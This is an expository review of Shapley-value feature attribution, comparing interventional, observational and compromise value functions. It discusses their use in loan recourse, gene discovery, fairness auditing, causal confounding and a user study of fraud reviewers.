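Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument that the interventional value function is the right one. They distinguish between a patient's real features and the numbers that go into the model. A patient's actual age and blood pressure may affect each other or have common causes, but the two numbers in the input don't affect each other. Each is a copy of a real feature, and together they cause the output.

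If someone changes the age entry, the other entries keep their usual joint distribution, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Computing this changes only the model's inputs, so it doesn't require knowing how age affects blood pressure. For the same reason, the scores don't measure what would happen to a patient if a doctor lowered their blood pressure.

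Lundberg and Lee presented the interventional estimate in Kernel SHAP as an approximation to the observational one, which they treated as the ideal. Others, including Aas and colleagues, set out to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the observational ideal was the wrong target and the interventional estimate was already the right one to use.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value on linear models and measured the error against $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the interventional value for a linear model. The observational values were therefore bound to have larger errors whenever the features were correlated.

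Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from axioms. Their dummy axiom concerns features that the model never uses. Feature $i$ is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, so that

$$f(x_i, x_{\text{rest}}) = f(x'_i, x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\ x'_i \text{ and } x_{\text{rest}},$$

and the axiom requires every dummy to get a score of zero. Interventional Shapley values satisfy it. Observational ones don't, as the 0.4 for $x_2$ shows.

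This is consistent with Shapley's proof that his value gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, because the theorem applies to the value function $v$, not the model $f$. In the observational table, adding $x_2$ to an empty set of known features raises the value from 0 to 0.8, so $x_2$ is not a dummy in the game even though $f$ does not depend on it.

Sundararajan and Najmi also give a stranger example. Let $f = 100x_1 + x_2$, and let the data contain $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally often. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1 = 1$ raises the output from 100 to 101, but the observational score of $x_2$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $x_2 = 0$ occurs only together with $x_1 = 1$, so a 0 is good evidence of a high output. That is true of the data, but someone who read the scores as a description of the model would conclude that increasing $x_2$ lowers the output.

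Another of their objections is weaker. They report that observational scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the scores for each model. In their example, they score only one feature in each separate model but both in the sum. If we score both features every time, the scores add up. The example instead shows that observational scores depend on which features the analyst includes.

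### Baseline Shapley and its uniqueness result

As an alternative, Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces the missing features with those of a single baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

They prove that, apart from some technical conditions, it is the only attribution method that satisfies five axioms. One is the dummy axiom. The other four are:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores.
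- Symmetry: features that are interchangeable in the model, the input and the baseline get equal scores.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its score.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score.

Unlike the classic theorem, this one is about the model itself and doesn't take $v$ as given. But its conclusion depends on the choice of axioms. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality makes integrated gradients the unique method. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, where the output is 216, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. It is hard to see why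 anyone should be certain that either division is right.

The theorem also holds for every baseline, so it can't help us choose one. And it can't settle the dispute with the observational side, because anyone who wants correlated features to share credit will reject the dummy axiom.

### Expected gradients belongs on the interventional side

If we draw baselines at random from the training data and average the Baseline Shapley scores, we get the interventional Shapley values. Expected gradients with training images averages integrated gradients scores in the same way. It draws each training image without regard to the photograph it is explaining, so it ignores any correlation between the two.

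For a linear model, both averages give $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so expected gradients gives 1 and 0 for $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, not 0.6 and 0.4. They can differ for nonlinear models, but expected gradients still satisfies the dummy axiom. If the network's output doesn't depend on a pixel, the slope for that pixel is zero everywhere, so its score is zero.

This holds for any distribution of baselines, even one of images that closely resemble the input, so no choice of baselines makes the method observational.

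### The case for following the data

Aas and colleagues say $v(S)$ should represent the model's output when we know only some of the features. The conditional expectation is the guess of that output with the smallest average squared error. They warn that assuming the features are independent can make explanations very wrong, even for a linear model. However, they measure error from the observational values, while Janzing and colleagues measure it from the interventional values, so neither side can persuade the other with its error figures.

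Frye and colleagues offer an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. The interventional method splices records together, and many of the results are impossible. It might combine an adult's height of 1.9 metres with a toddler's weight of 12 kilograms. The model has never processed such a patient, so its output could be almost anything, yet that output affects the scores. This is the out-of-distribution objection to ablation tests, applied to the attribution method itself.

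Its uncomfortable consequence is easiest to see when two features are always equal. The four models below then give the same output for every real record, so no test on real data could tell them apart.

| Model | Interventional scores at $(1,1)$ | Observational scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 10, −9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

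Whether the observational column is an advantage depends on the reader. It correctly shows that the models are equivalent on real data, but it hides that the last model will make badly wrong predictions if the two features ever stop being correlated, for example because a sensor fails.

Someone can exploit this freedom to hide what a model depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to reduce its dependence on the sex entry. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The two networks had similar observational scores.

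The zero is correct in the narrow sense that the fine-tuned network no longer responds to the sex entry. But the network presumably gets much the same information from other entries. An auditor who cares about unequal outcomes would want to know this, and the interventional score doesn't show it. A nonzero observational score doesn't prove that a model reconstructs sex either. If men's and women's incomes differ, sex would get a nonzero observational score even when the model uses only income.

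Their most convincing experiment is on outlier detection. They generated records with 20 features, which are normally either all near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five features take the opposite value from the other fifteen. An isolation forest, a method that detects outliers with random decision trees, classified every record correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. The interventional scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the features had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The observational scores failed far less often.

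This happens because splicing half of a record near 0 with half of a record near 1 creates a new outlier, so the interventional method compares the outlier being explained with other outliers. A method that breaks correlations is therefore a poor way to explain a model whose only purpose is to detect broken correlations.

Frye and colleagues also show that if a model's output equals the true probability of the label $y$, then the $v(S)$ used for observational scores is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the known features, which does not depend on the model. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten features, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the observational scores of a single forest trained on all ten. Observational scores therefore have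 the same strength and weakness as remove-and-retrain, which measures what the data can predict more than what one model does.

### A dilemma for Shapley explanations?

Kumar and colleagues accept the objections from both sides and call the choice between the value functions a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. In their example of an engineered feature $x_3 = x_1x_2$, fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ while drawing $x_3$ from another record almost always breaks the equation. Observational values need a separate model of how the features relate, and they change when the analyst adds a redundant feature.

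This last effect can be surprisingly large. If we add an exact copy of $x_2$ to the earlier example, where $f = x_1$ and the correlation is 0.8, $x_1$ comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 1. In the rest it follows $x_2$ or the copy and adds 0.2. Its score falls from 0.6 to 0.47, while $x_2$ and its copy get 0.27 each, so the two features the model ignores together get more credit than the only one it uses. With nine ignored features ($x_2$ and eight copies), the score of $x_1$ would be 0.28.

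Kumar and colleagues discuss one fix, which is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the third feature is known to be a copy of $x_2$, it always comes after $x_2$ and gets a score of zero. But the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes, which they consider a significant limitation.

Some of their criticism applies to both value functions. Let $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ with $x$ a standard normal variable. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the only feature gets a score of 2. A person who wanted a higher output might take the large positive score as a reason to increase $x$, but the output is already at its maximum. The critics conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance and recommend methods built for specific uses.

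Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a flaw. They recommend the interventional one, which is true to the model, for learning how a particular model behaves, and the observational one, which is true to the data, for using a model to learn about the world. They support this with examples on loans, gene activity and mortality. Two of the four coauthors, Lundberg and Lee, had themselves proposed SHAP with its observational definition, and also wrote the 2020 article on baselines with Sturmfels.

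The reply explains how to choose a value function, but either choice leaves practical difficulties. An engineer who chooses the interventional one gets scores that depend on impossible inputs, and a scientist who chooses the observational one has to estimate conditional distributions and decide which features to include.

Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, rewriting the model in terms of independent features, where the two value functions agree. But we would still have to choose which independent features to use, and the scores depend on that choice. For $f = x_1$, we could keep $x_1$ and replace $x_2$ with the part of it that $x_1$ can't predict. The scores at $(1,1)$ are then 1 and 0. Or we could keep $x_2$ and replace $x_1$ with the part that $x_2$ can't predict. Then $x_2$ gets 0.8 and the remainder gets 0.2. The features in each pair are independent, and the data give us no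 reason to prefer one pair. Averaging the two answers gives 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$, which are the original observational scores.

### Weighting by density

Yeh and colleagues look for a value function that respects both the model and the data. Their joint baseline Shapley values multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

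An impossible patient has a density near zero, so the model's output for that patient hardly counts. They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms which treat the model and the density alike. One of these axioms, robustness, requires that if two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ after weighting by the density, their values differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$.

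The density is easier to estimate than the conditional distributions. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to separate real records from artificial noise of known density $q$. If the classifier gives an input probability $c$ of being real, the input's estimated density is $q\,c/(1-c)$, so a probability of 0.9 means nine times the density of the noise. On 50 ImageNet classes, this classifier took 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 seconds for the second network that estimates observational values.

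They also repeated the test of hiding a network's dependence on sex in census data. The joint baseline score for sex barely changed. The interventional score became negative, and the observational scores fell by more than half, which contradicts the claim that observational values are immune to such manipulation. However, for one of the two observational estimators, they altered the second network directly, so this part of the test is evidence against the estimator more than the definition.

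The drawback is that the method's scores explain the product of $f$ and $p$ instead of $f$ alone, and they add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$. A model that outputs 1 for every input would get nonzero scores. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give an example with two independent standard normal features and $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly, so all the credit goes to $x_2$, which the model never uses.

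Yeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a deletion test on 50 images, where lower scores are better. Joint baseline values scored best on the product of output and density, at 0.207 against 0.270 for Baseline Shapley, but did worse on the model's output alone, at 0.549 against 0.504.

### Staying within a region

Taufiq and colleagues keep the interventional method but discard the impossible inputs. They choose a region $Z$ that contains most of the data and define

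$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\big].$$

A program draws the missing features as usual, uses a classifier to decide whether each spliced record lies in $Z$, and averages the model's outputs over the records that do. This takes little more computation than ordinary interventional values. Two models that agree everywhere in $Z$ get identical scores, however much they differ outside it.

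However, discarding records restores some of the correlation. For $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, let $Z$ contain all points where the two features differ by less than 2, which covers 99.8% of the data. If we fix $x_2 = 1$, only values of $x_1$ between −1 and 3 remain, and their average is 0.28 instead of 0. So $x_2$, which $f$ ignores, gets half of that, 0.14. The table compares the methods on this example. The joint baseline scores use the baseline $(0,0)$ and appear as shares of their total.

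| Value function | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$, which the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Restricted to a region with 99.8% of the data | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Joint baseline | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Restricted to a region with 89% of the data | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Observational | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both compromises violate the dummy axiom, but users can at least adjust the region's size. Enlarging the region brings the scores closer to the interventional values but gives less protection from strange inputs. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the choice to the user.

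They tested it with $f = x_1$ and a correlation of 0.85. The restricted method wrongly gave $x_2$ the larger score for 4% of 500 points, compared with more than 30% for the observational method. They then made the model depend strongly on $x_2$ as well, but only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. The interventional method now gave $x_2$ the larger score for more than half of the points, and the restricted method did so for about 10%.

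They also built classifiers that used only race for realistic records and switched to two irrelevant columns for spliced ones. On the COMPAS records and on data about crime in US communities, the restricted method ranked race first for most people and never ranked an irrelevant column first. But they used the same region $Z$ to build the deceptive classifier and to detect it. An auditor would have to estimate the region, and any spliced records mistakenly included in it would bring back some of the deception.

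## Loans, genes and fraud review: which choice serves which purpose

Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for examining a model and observational values for learning about the world, and Sarpong and Commey give similar advice. The experiments support this advice less strongly than they appear to, because the result of the loan experiment was almost inevitable, and in the gene experiment a method that needs much less computation did about as well as observational values.

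### Loan applicants

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. Following each ranking from the top, they set up to ten features, one at a time, to their averages in the data. After each change they recorded the model's log odds of default, which are a linear function of the features. Changing features in the interventional order lowered the predicted risk far more than changing them in the observational order.

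This follows from the definition of interventional Shapley values, because setting a feature of a linear model to its mean lowers the output by exactly that feature's value. No ranking can therefore lower the output faster than one that starts with the largest value. The experiment is an ablation test that uses the baseline as its replacement value, so ranking by interventional value would perform best on any dataset.

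(The guarantee needs a ranking by signed score. At one point Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as going by absolute size. An applicant who followed that would sometimes "correct" a feature that was helping, such as a high income.)

Observational scores can mislead an applicant who wants to change the model's prediction. Suppose the model's output is the applicant's debt, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Debt has a correlation of 0.8 with the number of credit cards, which the model ignores. For an applicant one standard deviation above average in debt and two above average in cards, the interventional scores are 1 for debt and 0 for cards, while the observational scores are 0.2 and 0.8. An applicant who trusted the observational scores would start by cancelling cards, which would not change the prediction.

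So interventional values are the better choice for this purpose because of how they are defined, not because of the experiment. They also cover less than the applicant wants to know. Each score describes a change to one entry in the record with the others left alone, but applicants can't change their age to the average, and someone who pays off a loan changes several entries at once.

### Leukaemia genes

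A cancer biologist who wants to know which genes determine the response to a drug has little interest in one particular model. For this case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, and adding Gaussian noise. The researchers thus had realistic correlations between genes and knew which genes were causal.

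The genes were ranked by their average absolute Shapley value in a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional ranking at each position in the list. Both beat a random order, which would put about four causal genes in the first hundred.

The Lasso explains much of this gap. It penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so it tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Suppose two genes almost always have the same activity and need a total weight of 1. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have the same penalty, so noise in the data determines which the model learns. It may drop the causal gene, which then gets an interventional score of zero. Observational values split the credit between the two genes, so the causal gene stays on the list.

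Changing the model can also spread credit across correlated features. The Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared weights, which sum to 1 for $(1, 0)$ and only 0.5 for $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the even split gets a smaller penalty. Interventional values recovered more causal genes with an Elastic Net than with the Lasso, and about as many as observational values did with the Lasso. Estimating the observational values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

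The improvement came from spreading credit over correlated genes, and the value function was only one way to do that. Biologists already use the Elastic Net for this reason. This approach may not work for deep networks or other nonlinear models, a question Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

Spreading credit also makes it harder to tell which genes are causal. Because the 40 causal genes were chosen at random, a gene that closely tracks one of them has only about a 4% chance of being causal itself. A high observational score therefore means that the gene *or something correlated with it* matters. Researchers can use these scores to shortlist genes for laboratory tests, but not to identify the causal ones.

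The order of the shortlist is even less reliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two collinear features have equal causal effects and the same position in the causal structure, models that predict equally well can rank them in opposite orders. It also proves that switching to observational values does not prevent this.

The sizes of the scores are more stable than their order, though. With a correlation of 0.99 and the input $(1, 1)$, a model that uses only $x_1$ gives observational scores of 0.505 for $x_1$ and 0.495 for $x_2$, and a model that uses only $x_2$ gives 0.495 and 0.505. A biologist should treat such near-ties as ties, and needs error bars to identify them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that existing software for observational importances provides no confidence intervals with established guarantees,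 and aims to provide them.

### Credit for a feature the model never saw

The third experiment uses data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, so its interventional score is zero. When they included BMI among the features to explain, it received a nonzero observational score because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features' scores shrank.

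An observational score can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. This is a nuisance for an engineer debugging the model, but Chen and colleagues see a use for it in lending. A lender may leave race out of a model that still depends on race through other inputs, and an observational score for race might reveal this. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find these proxies.

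Both can miss one. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reprints *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), which gives an example. In it, $x_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the model's output is $x_1$, and the protected feature is $x_1^2$. People with $x_1 = \pm 2$ are therefore in group 4, and people with $x_1 = \pm 1$ are in group 1.

The average output is 0 in both groups, so learning someone's group does not change the expected output. The observational score for the group is therefore zero for everyone. The correlation between $x_1$ and the group is also zero. But if a lender refuses everyone whose output is above 1.5, it refuses half of group 4 and nobody in group 1.

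The thesis concludes that looking only at the protected feature's score is not enough. It proposes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second classifier that predicts each person's group from the Shapley values of the *other* features. If it does better than chance on new people, these values differ between the groups. This can expose biases that cancel in the output, for example when one feature raises a group's predictions and another lowers them by the same amount.

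The inspector has to be flexible enough to detect the pattern. In the example with $x_1^2$, the score of $x_1$ is $x_1$ itself. A decision tree could recover the group perfectly, but the logistic regression that the thesis uses as its inspector would do no better than chance.

The thesis also compares the two value functions, using linear models on four prediction tasks from US census data. The measure is AUC, the probability that the inspector gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. On the income task, the AUC was 0.736438 with interventional values and 0.736439 with observational ones. The two AUCs were just as close on the other three tasks.

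This is weak evidence that the choice does not matter for fairness. With a linear model, both kinds of score are linear functions of the same features, so a linear inspector can usually get the same information from either. The inspector's coefficients were also nearly identical, apart from one flipped sign that looks like a misprint. Linearity explains that similarity less well when features are as correlated as age and marital status, which suggests that the two software settings produced almost the same scores.

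### Testing for proxies directly

An auditor can also leave the model aside and measure what each feature reveals. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes such a test for lending. It flags a feature $X$ as a proxy for membership of a group ($Z = 1$) if membership is common enough in any region $R$ of the feature's values:

$$\max_R\, P(Z = 1 \mid X \in R) \ge T.$$

The test catches the example above, because anyone with $x_1 = 2$ certainly belongs to group 4.

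Taking the maximum matters because an average can hide effects on a small number of people. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a group, and 2% of the group's members have a code in their record that nobody else has. The correlation between the code and the group is only 0.10, but anyone with the code is certain to be in the group, and a complex model could treat these people differently.

The threshold $T$ depends on the size of the group. Sharma fixes the strength of evidence $B$, which is how many times more common the region's values are among members than among non-members. If the group's share of the population is $\pi$, then

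$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}.$$

With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, but 37% for one that makes up 3%. Using 95% for both would require about 32 times as much evidence to flag a proxy for the smaller group.

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so it misses features that reveal the group only in combination. It also does not show whether a model uses the proxy. Interventional scores suit that question well because it is about the model. An auditor could use the test to find candidate proxies and interventional scores to see which of them affect the predictions.

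Neither step shows how much of a gap between groups runs through features a lender may legitimately consider. Rajamanickam (*Decomposing Discrimination*, 2026) uses causal methods to estimate this for 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State. Refusal rates differed by 7.9 percentage points between racial groups, and Rajamanickam estimates that about 77% of this gap ran through financial features such as income and debt. The remaining 23% is meant as a lower bound on direct discrimination.

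The split depends on a doubtful assumption. The proof treats applicants with the same recorded finances as comparable, which requires that nothing unmeasured affects both their finances and the lender's decision. But the paper names inherited wealth as an unmeasured factor that affects both.

### Correlations do not recover causes

Chen and colleagues report that their mortality model gave negative weights to waist circumference and systolic blood pressure. The interventional scores reflect these weights correctly, but that doesn't mean a larger waist protects against death. Observational scores, though true to the data, can mislead readers about the world in the same way.

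Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test against the doctor's orders. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$):

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}.$$

In this simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes.

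For a patient with a glucose reading of 135 who ate 85 units of carbohydrate, Bayes' rule gives the probability of diabetes given each set of known features.

| Known features | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Carbohydrates | 15% |
| Glucose | 37% |
| Both | 3% |

The glucose reading alone is suspicious, but the large breakfast explains it. With a breakfast of 35 units, the same reading would have meant a 99% chance of diabetes.

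For a model that predicts these probabilities, the observational Shapley value of carbohydrates is the average of what they add when they come first (0) and when they come second (3% − 37%), or about −17 percentage points. Glucose gets +5. A reader could easily conclude from these values that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Interventional values have the same problem. The model's log odds are $0.4G - 0.16C$ plus a constant, so carbohydrates get an interventional score of $-0.16 \times (85 - 60) = -4$ on that scale.

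The negative score describes the evidence correctly, and a good doctor would discount the reading in the same way. It is wrong only if taken as a claim about causes. Scientists are often looking for causes, which limits the case for observational values.

This happens because glucose is a collider, meaning that breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Once we know the glucose level, evidence for one cause counts against the other. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, with glucose and average blood sugar as the other features, a high BMI appeared to protect against diabetes for the same reason. The leukaemia experiment could not reveal this problem, because gene activity affected the simulated drug response but not the reverse.

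Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. To score feature $X_j$ in the context of a set of features $S$, it uses

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

An experimenter sets the context features and observes $X_j$. When the experimenter sets the glucose level, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, so there is no explaining away and carbohydrates score exactly zero.

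Martin and Haufe's scores don't satisfy completeness. For this patient, glucose keeps its +5 points and carbohydrates get 0, although the probability fell by 12 points, from 15% to 3%. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating $X_j$ differently from its context removes the false association. But because the scores don't add up to the change in the prediction, they suit a scientist better than someone who wants to know why the model gave this patient a 3% risk.

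The method also needs a causal graph that shows which features affect which. Martin and Haufe used one for eight signalling proteins, including PKC and PKA. Looking at these two alone, higher PKC goes with slightly higher PKA. Observational values gave PKC a mixed or even negative relevance to PKA, but the cc-Shapley values kept the positive relation. Nobody has a complete graph for 1,000 genes, and working out part of it may be the purpose of the study.

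Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate causal effects without the causal graph. They trained a network on simulated datasets with known causes to predict how much an outcome would change if someone changed each feature. On new simulated data with five features, linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, its estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP values. The network's correlation fell to 0.79 with Gaussian noise, where it is often impossible to tell from the data which variable causes the other.

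They also used real records from an e-mail marketing experiment, adding a column that leaked the outcome. SHAP ranked that column first. FADO also gave it a large effect, and underestimated the effect of the e-mail itself, putting it near zero. A different attribution method can't supply causal information that is missing from both the data and the assumptions.

### Fraud reviewers

In these examples, it is possible to work out the right answer. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate question, whether the choice of value function helps people make decisions, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets: one on card fraud, two on credit, one on income and one on maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They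 then judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The study compared eight formulations of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. Two are the interventional and observational formulations. Three others use zero, the feature's mean, or a value drawn uniformly from the feature's range. The "joint-marginal" version draws each missing feature from a separate record. The counterfactual version uses altered records that get a different prediction, and the filtered version uses records whose model outputs fall in a chosen range.

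The last three columns of the table are odds ratios. Those for accuracy and confidence are relative to cases that had no explanation, and those for clarity to the average explanation.

| Formulation | Deletion score (lower is better) | Top feature correct | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 90% | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 83% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
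| Uniform | 0.15 | 86% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Interventional | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 82% | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Observational | 0.16 | 63% | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 53% | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.18 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No formulation reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. For the joint-marginal version, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7.

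Confidence did rise, most of all with observational values. The odds ratio of 1.58 means that if people felt strongly confident in 30% of cases without an explanation, they would feel that way in about 40% of cases with one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine. Higher confidence without better decisions is a reason to worry, but direct evidence of this bias would be people accepting *wrong* model scores more often when they saw an explanation.

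It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the observational values themselves. Computing Shapley values for each case would have been too slow, so a neural network predicted them. The table's third column shows how often the network's top feature matched the one from a slower, more accurate calculation. They matched only 63% of the time for observational values and 53% for counterfactual ones. These two formulations raised confidence the most, and participants often saw the wrong feature at the top of the chart. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between formulations to their definitions rather than to approximation error, but that is doubtful for these two.

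The deletion test was a poor guide to what people found clear. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. This version of the test measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues do not state which replacement value they used. If they used zero, the test would have favored the zero baseline. That baseline's lead is also small compared with the variation between datasets and models (standard deviation 0.08 for the zero baseline and 0.10 for the interventional version).

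They then tested whether any of their automatic measures predicted clarity or confidence for individual cases. None was positively associated with either. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

The results may not carry over to professional fraud teams. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, only one of the five datasets concerned fraud, and for every dataset, most participants said they had no expertise in its subject. The sessions were also too short to show whether reviewers learn over time which explanations to trust.
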